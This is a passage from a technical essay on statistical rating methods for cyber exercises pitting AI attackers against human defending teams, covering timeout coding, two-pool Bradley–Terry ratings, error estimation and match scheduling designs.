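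Cyber exercises might show the opposite pattern. Strong chess players draw because they make few mistakes. A match on a range may time out because a weak attacker can't find the server and weak defenders can't find the attacker, while two strong opponents may finish within an hour. That would make β₁ negative, but no single exercise has enough matches to test this. The correspondence data are little help either, because Glickman left out games that ended when a player exceeded the time limit.

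The range itself is another likely cause of timeouts. On chatbot leaderboards, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted ties better than the closeness of the two models' ratings. Ignoring ties when updating ratings made four rating systems' predictions 1–3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the test still included ties. The improvement is small, and a voter judging two answers equally good is not much like an attacker running out of time. Still, a large network with a short time limit will produce timeouts whoever is playing. If an exercise uses several ranges, the organiser should first compare their timeout rates. With enough matches, the organiser can then give each range its own tie parameter.

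### Graded outcomes

A timeout hides how far the attacker got. Referees can instead record the highest stage that it reached, such as no foothold, a foothold on one machine, spread to other machines, or the objective. An ordered model uses all four results and still gives each participant one rating:

log-odds that the attacker gets at least as far as stage k = μₖ + a − d

Each stage after the first has its own attacker advantage, and μ₁ > μ₂ > μ₃ because every attack that spreads also had a foothold. The negatives of these numbers are called cut-points because they divide a scale of attacking success into four parts.

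Suppose that an average attacker meets an average team, and that the odds are 3 to 1 for at least a foothold, 1 to 1 for at least spread and 1 to 3 for the objective. Each of the four results then has a probability of 25%. An attacker rated ln 3, or 191 points, above average has three times the odds at every stage:

| Highest stage reached | Average attacker | Attacker at +191 |
|---|---|---|
| No foothold | 25% | 10% |
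| Foothold only | 25% | 15% |
| Spread, but not the objective | 25% | 25% |
| Objective | 25% | 50% |

The two cut-points in Rao and Kupper's model lie at equal distances on either side of an even match. Chess needs this symmetry because swapping the order in which the players are listed must not change the probabilities. Attackers and defenders have fixed roles, so their cut-points need not be symmetric or evenly spaced. In *Cybersecurity AI*, for example, the step from the user flag to the root flag was about twice as large as the step from initial access to the user flag. Awarding one point per stage and averaging would treat the two steps as equal.

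Partial results are worth keeping when full successes are rare. Kargi and Salinas give an example from a different setting, where language models judge chatbot answers. When they reduced each judge's scores to win, tie or loss, the resulting ratings differed from human-derived ratings by an average of 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge. Using the size of the score difference reduced the average error to about 18 points. Part of that gain came from correcting the judges' bias towards stronger models, and the researchers had human ratings to calibrate against. An exercise has no such reference for the value of a foothold, which is a good reason to estimate the cut-points from the results instead of assigning partial credit by hand.

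The ordered model also assumes that an attacker's advantage is the same at every stage. The two attackers in the invented exercise violate this assumption. If the possible results are removal, timeout and objective, in that order, the slow attacker is 358 points better at avoiding removal and the fast one is 132 points better at reaching the objective. The fitted model combines these into a single rating that puts the slow attacker 60 points ahead, which describes neither skill. An organiser can check the assumption by fitting an ordinary win–loss model separately at each stage. If the rankings differ by more than chance would explain, it is better to publish two ratings, one for getting in or staying in and one for reaching the objective.

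### Time to the objective

An organiser who records when events happen in a match doesn't have to decide how to score a timeout. The organiser estimates how quickly each attacker reaches its objective and treats unfinished matches as censored, meaning the organiser knows only that success would have taken longer than the time available. Leaving those matches out, or counting them as successes at six hours, would make a slow attacker look quick.

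Suppose that the invented exercise had a six-hour limit. The fast attacker's ten decided matches lasted 2 hours on average, and the slow attacker's four lasted 4 hours. Adding the timeouts gives 32 hours of play for the fast attacker and 64 for the slow one. The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the hours of play, and if the rates are constant they also give forecasts for other time limits:

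| | Fast attacker | Slow attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached per hour | 5/32 = 0.16 | 3/64 = 0.05 |
| Removals per hour | 5/32 = 0.16 | 1/64 = 0.02 |
| Forecast wins with a 6-hour limit | 42% | 23% |
| Forecast wins with a 24-hour limit | 50% | 58% |

The fast attacker reaches its objective at more than three times the slow attacker's rate, but the defending teams also remove it at ten times the rate. Speed matters more under a six-hour limit, while stealth matters more under a 24-hour limit. A ranking from a one-day exercise may therefore be wrong for intruders who have weeks.

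If the attacker reaches its objective at a constant rate α and the defending team removes it at a constant rate β, the probability that the attacker succeeds first is α / (α + β), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the rates as strengths. With no time limit, the slow attacker would win 75% of its matches, the same figure as when the timeouts are dropped. To rate many participants, an organiser can model the logarithm of the objective rate as a constant plus a − d, and fit a second model of the same form for the removal rate.

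Constant rates are a strong assumption. An attacker spends its first minutes scanning, when success is almost impossible, and it may slow down later, as the undefended attacker on the military network did. The proportional hazards model, a standard method in medical statistics, allows the rate to rise and fall over a match as long as one attacker's rate stays a fixed multiple of another's. Even with this model, a 24-hour forecast would be guesswork if no match had run longer than six hours.

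Censoring must also be unrelated to how the match was going. If referees end hopeless attacks early to free up the range, the analysis loses hours in which the attacker was making no progress and overestimates its success rate. A time limit fixed in advance avoids this bias. Treating a removal like a timeout assumes that the attacker was otherwise as likely to succeed as one that nobody had caught. That assumption is doubtful because defenders tend to catch attackers whose activity becomes noticeable as they approach the target.

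### Choosing a treatment

The amount of data limits the choice. The 24 matches in the invented exercise include 10 timeouts, which would fix a shared tie parameter only to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For each attacker alone, the factor is about 2. As rough guidance:

| Data available | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 10 matches per participant | Win–loss codings, with half-wins as a middle case |
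| At least 10 timeouts and 10 decided matches in the whole exercise | One shared tie parameter |
| At least 10 matches ending at each stage | Ordered model; merge any stages that have fewer |
| Reliable times and at least 10 objectives reached in the whole exercise | Time to objective, as a supplement |
| About 30 or more matches per participant | Separate tie tendencies |

Most live exercises will be in the first row. The main rating should follow the winning condition the organiser announced before play, even if another coding looks fairer afterwards.

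The organiser should also publish the ratings under at least one other coding. The most useful pair is the two extremes, one counting every timeout as a defender win and the other as an attacker win. If two attackers have played the same number of matches against equal opposition, the one that leads at both extremes also leads under half-wins, under any other fixed value for a timeout, and when timeouts are dropped. This is not guaranteed with uneven schedules, so the organiser should then fit the intermediate codings as well.

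If the extreme codings produce different rankings, as they do for the fast and slow attackers, a single ranking would mostly reflect the choice of coding. The organiser can then report the two attackers as unranked and list each one's wins, removals and timeouts beside the ratings. Readers worried about quick theft can look at the wins, while those worried about intruders who stay hidden for months can look at the removals and timeouts.

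## What a rating across two pools can and cannot say

Once the organiser has settled how to score matches, the two-pool model can produce ratings for everyone, and the natural way to publish them is one league table. To make one, the organiser folds the attacker advantage μ into the attackers' ratings and adds a round number to everything. If the defending teams average 1500, the first invented exercise, with two attackers and the teams North and South, becomes:

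| Participant | Rating |
|---|---|
| South | 1735 |
| Attacker 2 | 1545 |
| Attacker 1 | 1385 |
| North | 1265 |

The win probabilities are right. Attacker 2 leads North by 280 points, which means odds of 5 to 1, as in the original results. But no set of matches between attackers and defenders can support the conclusion that Attacker 2 is better at attacking than North is at defending, or that South is the most skilled participant, though the table may suggest both.

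### Which differences have a meaning

Write A for an attacker's rating in such a table and D for a team's, both in log-odds. The predicted log-odds of an attacker win are A − D. As with a single pool, adding the same constant c to every rating changes no prediction, because

(A + c) − (D + c) = A − D

An attacker rated 1650 wins 64% of matches against a team rated 1550, and so does an attacker rated 1850 against a team rated 1750. Only the difference between ratings is meaningful, so an attacker rated 1650 is not twice as strong as one rated 825.

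If μ stays separate, the model has a second free constant, because the organiser can also add c to every attacker's rating and subtract it from μ. Setting each pool's mean rating to zero fixes both constants.

Setting the two pools' averages equal, with AI attackers and human teams both at 1500 and no μ, is a claim about the results rather than a convention, because it forces the average attacker and the average team to be an even match, whatever happened on the range. Requiring equal averages also leaves the zero point open. According to Fang and colleagues, when the matches connect everyone, a linear rule fixes the zero point only if the weights it puts on the ratings do not add up to zero. Here the attackers' weights are positive, the teams' are negative, and they cancel.

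The following statements about the invented exercise show what survives a shift:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attacker 2 is about 160 points above Attacker 1 | Against any given team, Attacker 2's odds of winning are 2.5 times as high |
| South is 470 points above North | Any given attacker's odds are 15 times as high against North as against South |
| Attacker 2 is 190 points below South | Attacker 2 wins 25% of its matches against South, on this range and under these rules |
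| Attacker 2 attacks better than North defends | None |

The third statement needs its last clause. Suppose the organiser shortens the time limit, which halves every attacker's odds. All attackers' ratings then drop by 120 points relative to all teams' ratings, and Attacker 2's lead over North shrinks from 280 points to 160, although no one has become less skilled. The first two statements would still hold.

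A round-robin winning percentage gives each participant a single number and needs no zero point. Butler and Whelan define it as the share of games a team would be expected to win if it played every other team equally often. In a two-pool exercise, an attacker's percentage would be its average win probability against all the defending teams. Attacker 1 gets 39% (67% against North and 12% against South) and Attacker 2 gets 54%, the same order as in the ratings. The percentage depends on which teams took part, and adding another strong defending team would lower it for every attacker.

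### Reading the attacker advantage

If μ is 0.4, an attacker of average rating beats a team of average rating 60% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60. The share of matches that attackers won can differ from this, because it depends on who played whom. The average over all possible pairings tends to be slightly closer to 50%, because the favourite's chances rise more slowly as a pairing becomes more lopsided. In the invented exercise, μ corresponds to a 45% chance of an attacker win, while the average over the four pairings is 47%.

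Suppose that μ is 0.4 in one exercise and −0.4 in the next, so that the average attacker's chance falls from 60% to 40%. The headline would be that human defenders have overtaken AI. But μ combines three things:

μ = ease of the range and rules + average attacking skill − average defending skill

The fall of 0.8 could be due to a harder range, better teams or worse attackers, and the fall alone doesn't show which. It could also be due to chance, because with 40 matches in each exercise the standard error of the change is at least 0.45.

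*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test where language models set questions for each other and criticise the answers. The researchers considered rating question-setters and critics separately but decided against it, because when an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake, and these explanations would move the ratings in opposite directions. They settled instead for a model with two pools, answerers and question-setters. This model has the same free constant as the ratings of attackers and teams.

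An organiser of cyber exercises can do better if some participants return. Suppose that the same AI attacker played in both exercises, and so did one defending team:

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker advantage μ | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Returning attacker's rating a | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Returning team's rating d | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

If the returning attacker is as strong as before, its rating rose because the average attacker was 0.3 weaker in the second exercise. If the returning team is also unchanged, its rating fell because the average team was 0.3 stronger. These two changes explain 0.6 of the fall in μ, and the remaining 0.2 must come from a harder range or stricter rules. With only the returning attacker, the organiser could not tell how much of the other 0.5 came from stronger teams and how much from the range or rules. If the range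 and rules were identical in both exercises, one unchanged participant from either pool would be enough.

These conclusions assume that the returning participants have not changed. An organiser can keep an attacker's software fixed, but a human team's skill may change between exercises. If the returning team had improved by 0.4, the average team would be 0.7 stronger instead of 0.3, and the same table would imply that the second range was 0.2 *easier*. The results therefore depend heavily on which participants are used to link the scales of the two exercises.

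### Swapping roles

Another proposed remedy is to have everyone play both sides, as football teams play both at home and away. Davidson and Beaver's model, published in 1977, adds a single order effect to the Bradley–Terry formula, for instance for a taste test in which people tend to prefer whatever they try first. Applied to attack and defence, it gives each participant one skill θ for both jobs:

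log-odds that i, attacking, beats j, defending = μ + θᵢ − θⱼ

Suppose X has odds of 6 to 1 of winning when it attacks Y, and Y has odds of 2 to 3 when it attacks X. Multiplying the two odds cancels the difference in skill and gives 4, so the attacking role multiplies the attacker's odds by 2, the square root of 4. Dividing the first odds by the second cancels the effect of the role and gives 9, so X's greater skill multiplies its odds by 3, the square root of 9. In Elo points, the role is worth about 120 and the difference in skill is about 191.

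This calculation depends on attack and defence being one skill. Without that assumption, the same results fit a range that favours neither side, with these strengths:

| | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 1 |

X's attack against Y's defence is again 6 to 1, and Y's attack against X's defence is 2 to 3, but now there is no role effect and both participants are twice as strong in attack as in defence. More matches would not show which description is right. Butler and Whelan describe the general version, in which a football team at home and the same team away count as two separate teams. With t teams there are 2t strengths, one of them redundant. Home versions play only away versions, so this is also a two-pool exercise and has the same free constant.

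When participants swap roles, their ratings can show which of them lean more towards attack. Butler and Whelan point out that the model gives the probability that a team's home version would beat its own away version, which measures the gap between the two. The equivalent in a cyber exercise is the probability that a participant's attack would beat its own defence. If this is 67% for X and 90% for Z, Z leans more towards attack than X does. Neither figure shows that Z attacks better than it defends, because a range that is harder for attackers would lower both.

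Games between language models suggest that a single skill rating often describes a model poorly. *SocialGym* (2026) rates models separately in the two roles of six games in which some players hide their identity. If the roles differed only by a fixed advantage, the gap between a model's two ratings would be about the same for every model in a given game. In Resistance, the gap ran from 220 points in one direction for GPT-5-mini to 447 in the other for Qwen2.5-3B. Some of this spread must be sampling error, but a fixed advantage could hardly explain both gaps.

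*SocialGym* also estimates how much of the gap comes from a game's rules by having all players move at random. In the game Chameleon, this puts the chameleon's side 200 points ahead, and the models add another 138 on average. The method treats random players as equally skilled in both roles, which is reasonable when neither side has any skill. It would be useless on a cyber range, because an attacker typing random commands would almost never break in and the defending side would appear to have an unlimited advantage.

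*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) avoids the issue by giving each agent a separate rating for each role, even though every agent played both roles against every other agent. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) uses a word game between civilians and undercover agents. It gives each model one rating and adds about 120 points for the civilian role, because civilians win two-thirds of the time against undercover agents "of equal skill". This assumes that the civilians and undercover agents being compared are equally skilled, but the win rate alone can't show whether they are.

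Leaving the role out of the rating altogether is worse. *Game Arena* (2026), which tests language models in the party game Werewolf, warns that ordinary ratings often mix a model's skill with the base win rate of the roles it drew. In an exercise where AIs always attack, a generous time limit would make every AI look skilled.

### Two systems that separate the player from the side

The published design closest to a cyber exercise comes from wargaming. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, discusses a board game in which the German player must capture Moscow within seven turns and the Russian player need only hold it. Wise expects a software agent to play one side better than the other, and so gives it a separate rating for each side. All the ratings come from a single fit, with their sum set to zero. Raising every rating by 100 points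 would not change the predictions, as Wise notes, but raising only one side's ratings would.

From the two ratings, Wise calculates an overall rating for each agent and an imbalance ρ for the game. With invented numbers:

| | As attacker | As defender | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +150 | −20 | +65 |
| Agent 2 | +50 | −180 | −65 |
| Average | +100 | −100 | 0 |

An agent's overall rating is the mean of its two ratings, and ρ is half the gap between the two averages, or 100 points. The attacker advantage μ is the full gap of 200 points, so comparing the two measures means doubling ρ. These values depend on the agents as well as the game. If developers had trained both agents harder on defence, ρ would be smaller even with the same map and rules. The overall rating also needs results from both sides, so it can't be calculated for an AI that only attacks.

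One website for the board game *Terra Mystica* separates players from sides in another way. Players choose among factions with different powers, so a faction may win often because it is strong or because strong players like it. The site rates both together: it adds each player's rating to their faction's rating, predicts the result from the difference between the two sums, and then updates both kinds of rating. As with models and toolkits, this works only if players switch factions, whereas the AIs in these exercises only attack. The method also assumes that a player's skill carries over between factions. This is more plausible in *Terra Mystica* than in a cyber exercise because players of every faction play the same game for the same kind of points.

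Separating role from skill in this way would require human teams to attack networks that AIs defend. That exercise would measure two more skills, human attack and AI defence, but it would not put AI attack and human defence on a common scale.

### Choosing a zero point

The zero point is a convention, so the organiser should choose one that readers can interpret and that won't move without their noticing. Plomecka and colleagues set the lowest-rated active model in each game to 0, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 1648 in chess. If that lowest model were retired, every other rating would fall by the gap between the bottom two. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) centres each group of models on 1500, so adding a very strong model would lower the others' ratings. *Impartial Games* (2022), which trains programs to play Nim, warns against comparing ratings from its own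 pool of programs with ratings from any other pool.

A rating scale sometimes has a natural zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses perfect play as its zero, because the program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Nobody knows what perfect attack or defence would be on a realistic network, but for defenders the undefended range is a useful zero at the other end of the scale. Attackers have no such baseline, because an attacker that does nothing never wins, so its rating would be minus infinity.

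The table should state its reference point in full, whichever one is chosen. *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, the manual for software that fits these models, gives a good baseball example that reports each team's ability relative to Baltimore when playing away from home.

### Errors belong to differences

The standard error of a single rating depends on the zero point too. Suppose that three attackers face the same team on the same range and each wins half its matches. Attackers A and B play 40 matches each, while C plays only 4. Their standard errors in Elo points are:

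| | C set to zero | A set to zero | Average set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 182 | 0 | 71 |
| B | 182 | 78 | 71 |
| C | 0 | 182 | 119 |
| Difference between A and B | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Difference between A and C | 182 | 182 | 182 |

In the first column, C's rating appears to have no uncertainty and A's and B's appear to have a lot, even though C has played the least. Because a rating is a distance from the zero point, making C the zero point adds the uncertainty about C to every other rating. The last two rows are the same in every column.

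Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show how the choice of zero point affects the error bars on ratings. Their example is a survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons between online activities. The software set the first activity, "Virtual Meeting", as the zero point by default. Because only 8 of the comparisons involved it, all 20 other activities had very wide error bars. Making the ratings sum to zero instead made most of the error bars much narrower and the one for "Virtual Meeting" wide. The researchers recommend this choice and prove that it gives the smallest total variance.

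In a two-pool exercise, centring each pool's ratings on zero is a sensible default. An organiser who prefers to use the undefended range as the zero point for teams will need many runs on that range.

Even with centred ratings, readers can't work out the error of a difference from the errors of the two ratings alone. In the last column above, combining 71 and 71 as if they were independent gives 100 points, but the correct error is 78. Errors in two ratings can also be closely linked because both participants have met the same opponents. Plomecka and colleagues publish a 95% interval for each model, from 1422 to 1496 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 1400 to 1467 for GPT-6 Astra in chess. The intervals overlap, but they don't show how certain the 23-point gap is.

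The organiser should therefore publish errors for the rating differences that readers will want, such as those between neighbouring attackers or neighbouring teams. Fitting software can calculate these errors from the covariances between the ratings. With a bootstrap, the organiser subtracts one rating from the other in each resample and measures how much the result varies. For a forecast about a named pair, the organiser should calculate the error of the whole sum μ + a − d in the same way.

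## Choosing who plays whom

The error on the rating gap between two attackers depends on which teams they meet as well as how many matches they play, so it can be much larger in one exercise than in another with the same number of matches. The organiser can see this before play starts from the match graph, which has a point for every participant and a line between each pair that plays. In a two-pool exercise, every line joins an attacker to a defending team, so the organiser can compare two attackers only through a team that both have met or through a longer chain of teams and other attackers.

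Statisticians plan farming and medical trials with the same kind of graph. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, put the treatments on one side and the fields or hospitals where they are tested on the other. A trial can estimate every difference between treatments only if the graph is in one piece. The same condition applies to attackers and teams, because if their graph splits into two parts, adding 500 points to every rating in one part changes no predicted result. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, conclude that there is then no basis for ranking participants in one part against those in the other.

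To check that a planned schedule connects all the participants, the organiser can pick any one of them and mark everyone it plays, then everyone they play, and so on. Anyone left unmarked belongs to a separate part. Connecting ten attackers and ten teams takes at least 19 pairings, one fewer than the number of participants. With only 19, the schedule splits in two if range failures void all the matches of one pairing, so it is wise to plan a few more.

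A connected graph can still have too few matches to compare attackers if the matches take place on several ranges, because each range has its own attacker advantage μ. Suppose attacker A meets a team on an easy range and attacker B meets the same team on a hard one. The graph connects the two attackers through that team, but A's better result could be due to the range rather than A's skill. The organiser can't tell which until some attacker and team have played each other on both ranges.

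### A comparison through three intermediaries

The smallest interesting case has three attackers and two teams. R is a reference attacker, meaning an unchanged attacker that plays many teams so that the organiser can compare them. W is a weak team and S a strong one. Each pairing plays four matches:

| Pairing | Attacker wins | Attacker losses | Log-odds of an attacker win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A v W | 3 | 1 | +1.10 |
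| R v W | 3 | 1 | +1.10 |
| R v S | 1 | 3 | −1.10 |
| B v S | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The fit rates B above A, although A has won 75% of its matches and B only 50%. A and R did equally well against W, so their ratings are equal. R's log-odds of winning were 2.20 lower against S than against W, so S is 382 Elo points stronger than W. B's log-odds against S were ln 3 = 1.10 higher than R's, so B is rated 191 points above R, and therefore above A.

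This lead is very uncertain. The variance of the log-odds from one pairing is approximately 1/wins + 1/losses, which is 4/3 for each of the first three pairings and 1 for the last. The comparison of A with B uses all four pairings, so the variances add to 5. The standard error is √5 = 2.24, or 388 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead is 191 ± 761 points, from 570 points worse than A to 952 points better. If R had won one more match against S, B's lead would have disappeared. If R had won two more, A would have led by 191 points.

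Without R, no match would connect attackers A and B, so there would be no estimate of the gap between them. Software that penalizes large ratings would still print one, as it would for unlinked models and toolkits. With the default penalty that Plomecka and colleagues use when scheduling games, A would come out about 60 points ahead of B, but that lead would reflect only A's better win rate.

### Errors and electrical resistance

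To calculate how much a proposed match would help, one can treat each pairing as an electrical resistor whose resistance is the variance of its log-odds. The variance of the rating gap between any two participants is then the resistance between their points on the graph. Resistances along a chain add, while two separate routes with resistances r₁ and r₂ have a combined resistance of r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is lower than either.

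When planning, the organiser doesn't know the results and can assume even odds. Four matches then have a resistance of 1, and eight have a resistance of 0.5. Suppose that there is time for four more matches in the example:

| Extra matches | Resistance between A and B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 347 points |
| Four more of A v W | 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 | 325 points |
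| Four of B v W | 1 + (1 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 1.75 | 230 points |

Repeating A against W improves only one of the four links between A and B, and the other three still contribute most of the error. Matches between B and W add a direct link, so that A and B share an opponent, and reduce the error more than five times as much for the same hours of play. In this calculation, an extra match never makes a comparison worse, as *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes for a closely related model, but many matches barely improve the comparison the organiser cares about.

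One-sided matches also provide less information, because the favourite nearly always wins. A match between an attacker and a team 400 points apart provides only a third as much as a match between equals. This is why the actual results in the example gave a standard error of 388 points rather than the 347 expected at even odds.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that when each pair has played many times, the error in estimated strengths grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do much better. With few matches per pair, a second source of error can outweigh the resistance, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). The example has only four matches per pair. If the true odds matched its results and the organiser repeated the exercise, nearly three-quarters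 of the repeats would contain a pairing that one side won 4–0, which leaves the plain fit without a finite answer. The resistance is a good guide for choosing between schedules, but the errors it predicts for a small exercise are likely to be too low.

### Pairings in real exercises

In many live exercises, one red team (the attackers) takes on every defending team. Western Washington University describes this format for the Pacific Rim regional of the US collegiate competition. In NATO's Locked Shields exercise, the defenders faced about 6,000 attacks during the final rehearsal in March 2026, according to Pihelgas, a regular participant. The match graph of such an exercise is a star with the red team at the centre. Any two defending teams are two steps apart, which makes them easier to compare. But because there is only one attacker, the results can't be used to rank attackers or to separate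 the red team's skill from the ease of the range.

Two collegiate finals in 2026 assigned attackers, some of them working with AI agents, to teams in different ways. At the Western regional, about 30 attackers took on all the teams, while at the national final each team faced its own group of two to four. Qweary, a red-team member at both, describes the formats in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026) and *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026).

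| Exercise | Defending teams | Attackers | What the pairings could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Rim regional | 13 | One red team | Teams |
| Locked Shields rehearsal, 2026 | 16 | One red team | Teams |
| Western regional final, 2026 | 9 | About 30, each attacking every team | Teams, and attackers if someone logs each one's matches |
| US national final, 2026 | 11 | Two to four for each team | Almost nothing across teams |

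At the national final, the graph separated the student teams from each other as well as from the AI team. Attackers rarely attacked another group's team because they might have interfered with their colleagues' work, so the graph had about as many disconnected parts as there were teams. The exception was one joint attack that the red team launched against all of them. If the organisers had logged it as a match against each team, it would have connected the graph, but with only one result per team. The all-AI team's seventh place therefore depends partly on which attackers it drew.

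The Western format connects all the attackers and defenders. Half of the eight student attackers used an AI system, and ratings could have compared them with the other half if the organisers had recorded who attacked whom and with what result. Qweary recounts that after the first day an official asked the red team to report only findings that were new, creative or especially damaging, so a log kept for scoring can be too incomplete for ratings.

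A star also requires the attacker at its centre to be the same for every team. In the 2025 Western qualifier, Claude came 10th but faced gentler attacks than the human teams. If the lower effort halved the red team's odds of success, Claude's rating would be 120 points too high. At the 2026 final, the red team's leader could also raise or lower the pressure on particular teams during play. Such changes may make for better training, but they mean that teams in effect face different attackers.

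Claude's later placings don't show how good it was either, because both the defender and the opposing teams changed between events. Anthropic reports that Claude came sixth of nine in the 2025 regional final, seven weeks after the qualifier. By then it had better tools, faced teams that had qualified, and did not have to defend some of the physical devices that the human teams did. An all-Claude team came fifth of nine in the 2026 final, again without having to defend some of the hardware.

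Regional events are connected even more weakly, since only a few teams advance to the national final. American sports leagues have a similar structure. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, describe a college football season in which most teams played 8 to 11 games inside their own conference and at most three outside it. They also simulated 101 equally strong competitors who played only members of their own and neighbouring groups. With about five or ten groups, the fit always had a finite solution. With about 21, it had none in 13% of the simulated seasons, even though all the groups were linked. The longer chain of groups was not the only cause, because each competitor also had fewer opponents in the smaller groups.

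### Reference attackers

Organisers sometimes have to keep each attacker with one team, for example because its operators work at that team's site. A reference attacker that plays every team can then connect the graph. Bailey and Cameron use the term queen-bee design for the equivalent trial, where one treatment appears in every block. They observe that scientists tend to like such designs because they were trained to compare everything with a control.

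The preference is not always justified. Suppose that ten AI attackers and ten teams take part, and each team has time for eight matches. The organiser could use all eight for the team's own attacker, give half of them to a reference attacker, give half to a neighbouring team's attacker, or have the team meet eight different attackers once each. At even odds, all these schedules use 80 matches, but the standard errors are very different:

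| Each team's eight matches | Error between two teams | Error between two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| All against its own attacker | No comparison | No comparison |
| Four against its own, four against a reference attacker | 246 points | 347 points |
| Four against its own, four against the next team's | 233 to 388 points | 233 to 388 points |
| One against each of eight attackers | About 176 points | About 176 points |

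Using a reference attacker works fairly well for comparing teams, which are two steps apart, but poorly for comparing the other attackers, which are four steps apart. It also uses half of the matches on an attacker whose rating may not matter to anyone. If the attackers can move between teams, spreading the matches widely is much better for both pools. This takes more preparation, because every team needs a fresh copy of the range for each new opponent. With one match per pairing, the organiser also can't tell whether a surprising result was luck or a real mismatch between that attacker and that team.

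Reference attackers are still useful when the other attackers can't move between teams, or when the organiser wants a link to past exercises. Unlike a human red team, a software attacker can be copied, so the organiser can run it against all the teams at once, on identical ranges, with the same time limit and compute budget. No team then gets gentler treatment or hears from another team what to expect.

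The reference attacker should win roughly half of its matches. One that always wins or always loses gives no information about the differences between teams, however often it plays. If the teams vary widely in strength, the organiser can use a stronger and a weaker reference attacker, provided that both play some of the same teams. Using two also makes the ratings less dependent on the peculiarities of either one. In the worked example, B's lead depended on R's three losses to S. If S had recognised R's methods from a training course, S's rating would be too high, and so would B's.

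### Balanced schedules

When every attacker can't meet every team, the organiser can still choose the missing pairings so that no comparison suffers more than the others. Bailey and Cameron call a design balanced if every two treatments appear together in the same number of blocks. For a cyber exercise, this means that every two attackers share the same number of teams. If each of v attackers meets r teams, each team meets k attackers, and every two attackers share λ teams, then

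r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1)

Seven attackers and seven teams can be scheduled with r = k = 3 and λ = 1. Team 1 meets attackers 1, 2 and 4, Team 2 meets attackers 2, 3 and 5, and each later team's list adds one to every number in the previous team's list, with 7 wrapping around to 1. This takes 21 pairings instead of all 49. Every two attackers share exactly one team, and every two teams share exactly one attacker, so the schedule is balanced for both pools. With four matches per pairing at even odds, the standard error of the rating difference between any two attackers is 161 points.

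An unbalanced schedule of the same size is less precise. If Team 1 meets attackers 1, 2 and 3, Team 2 meets 2, 3 and 4, and so on, some attackers share two teams and others share none, and the errors range from 155 to 186 points. Bailey and Cameron show that a balanced design, where one exists, is the best for its size by all the usual measures of precision, but that an unbalanced design with more blocks can provide more information. Keeping the design balanced is therefore not a good enough reason to turn away an eighth team.

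A balanced schedule is often impossible. With eight attackers and each team facing three of them, for example, the smallest one needs 56 teams. When balance is impossible, the organiser can aim to have every two attackers share nearly the same number of teams, then check the resistance for the comparisons that matter most.

### Rotating the order

Human teams learn and get tired during an exercise. Suppose a morning's practice halves every attacker's odds of success in the afternoon. If attacker A plays all its matches in the morning and an equally strong attacker B plays all its matches in the afternoon, A will be rated 120 points higher. This bias can't be detected from the match graph, which doesn't show when each match took place.

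For four attackers and four teams, this schedule avoids the problem:

| | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Fourth slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Team 2 | B | D | A | C |
| Team 3 | C | A | D | B |
| Team 4 | D | C | B | A |

Every attacker meets every team once and plays once in each slot. Each attacker also comes directly after every other attacker exactly once, so no attacker benefits more than another from following one that exhausts the defenders. If the exercise has to stop after three slots, all attackers will still have played equally often. With enough matches, the organiser can give each slot its own μ to estimate how much harder or easier attacks became during the day.

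The schedule can't cancel every effect of learning. Some teams learn faster than others, and a team may learn more from one attacker than from another. If two attackers run on the same model with different tools, facing one gives a team practice against the other. The organiser should place such attackers far apart in a team's day, even if that disturbs the pattern slightly.

The nearest equivalent on language-model leaderboards is the mirrored game. Plomecka and colleagues have each pair play in both orders from the same random starting condition. Playing both orders matters in a game such as Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, in which the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. A language model can start the second game with no memory of the first, but a human team can't forget a network it has already seen. Its second match therefore needs a cyber range of similar difficulty with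 different weaknesses, and the organiser has to check whether the difficulty really is similar.

### Letting the results choose the next match

A schedule can also respond to the results as they come in. Plomecka and colleagues do this on Game Arena, the platform behind their leaderboard. For most games, their scheduler begins with a target of 20 matches for each pair in each order. About every four minutes it refits the ratings and calculates a confidence for each pair that has played:

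q = Φ(gap between the ratings / standard error of the gap)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so q is roughly the probability that the higher-rated model is stronger. The target stays the same up to q = 0.95, then falls, slowly at first. A target of 100 would drop to 78 at q = 0.98 and to 48 at q = 0.99. This shifts matches toward the pairs whose order is still in doubt.

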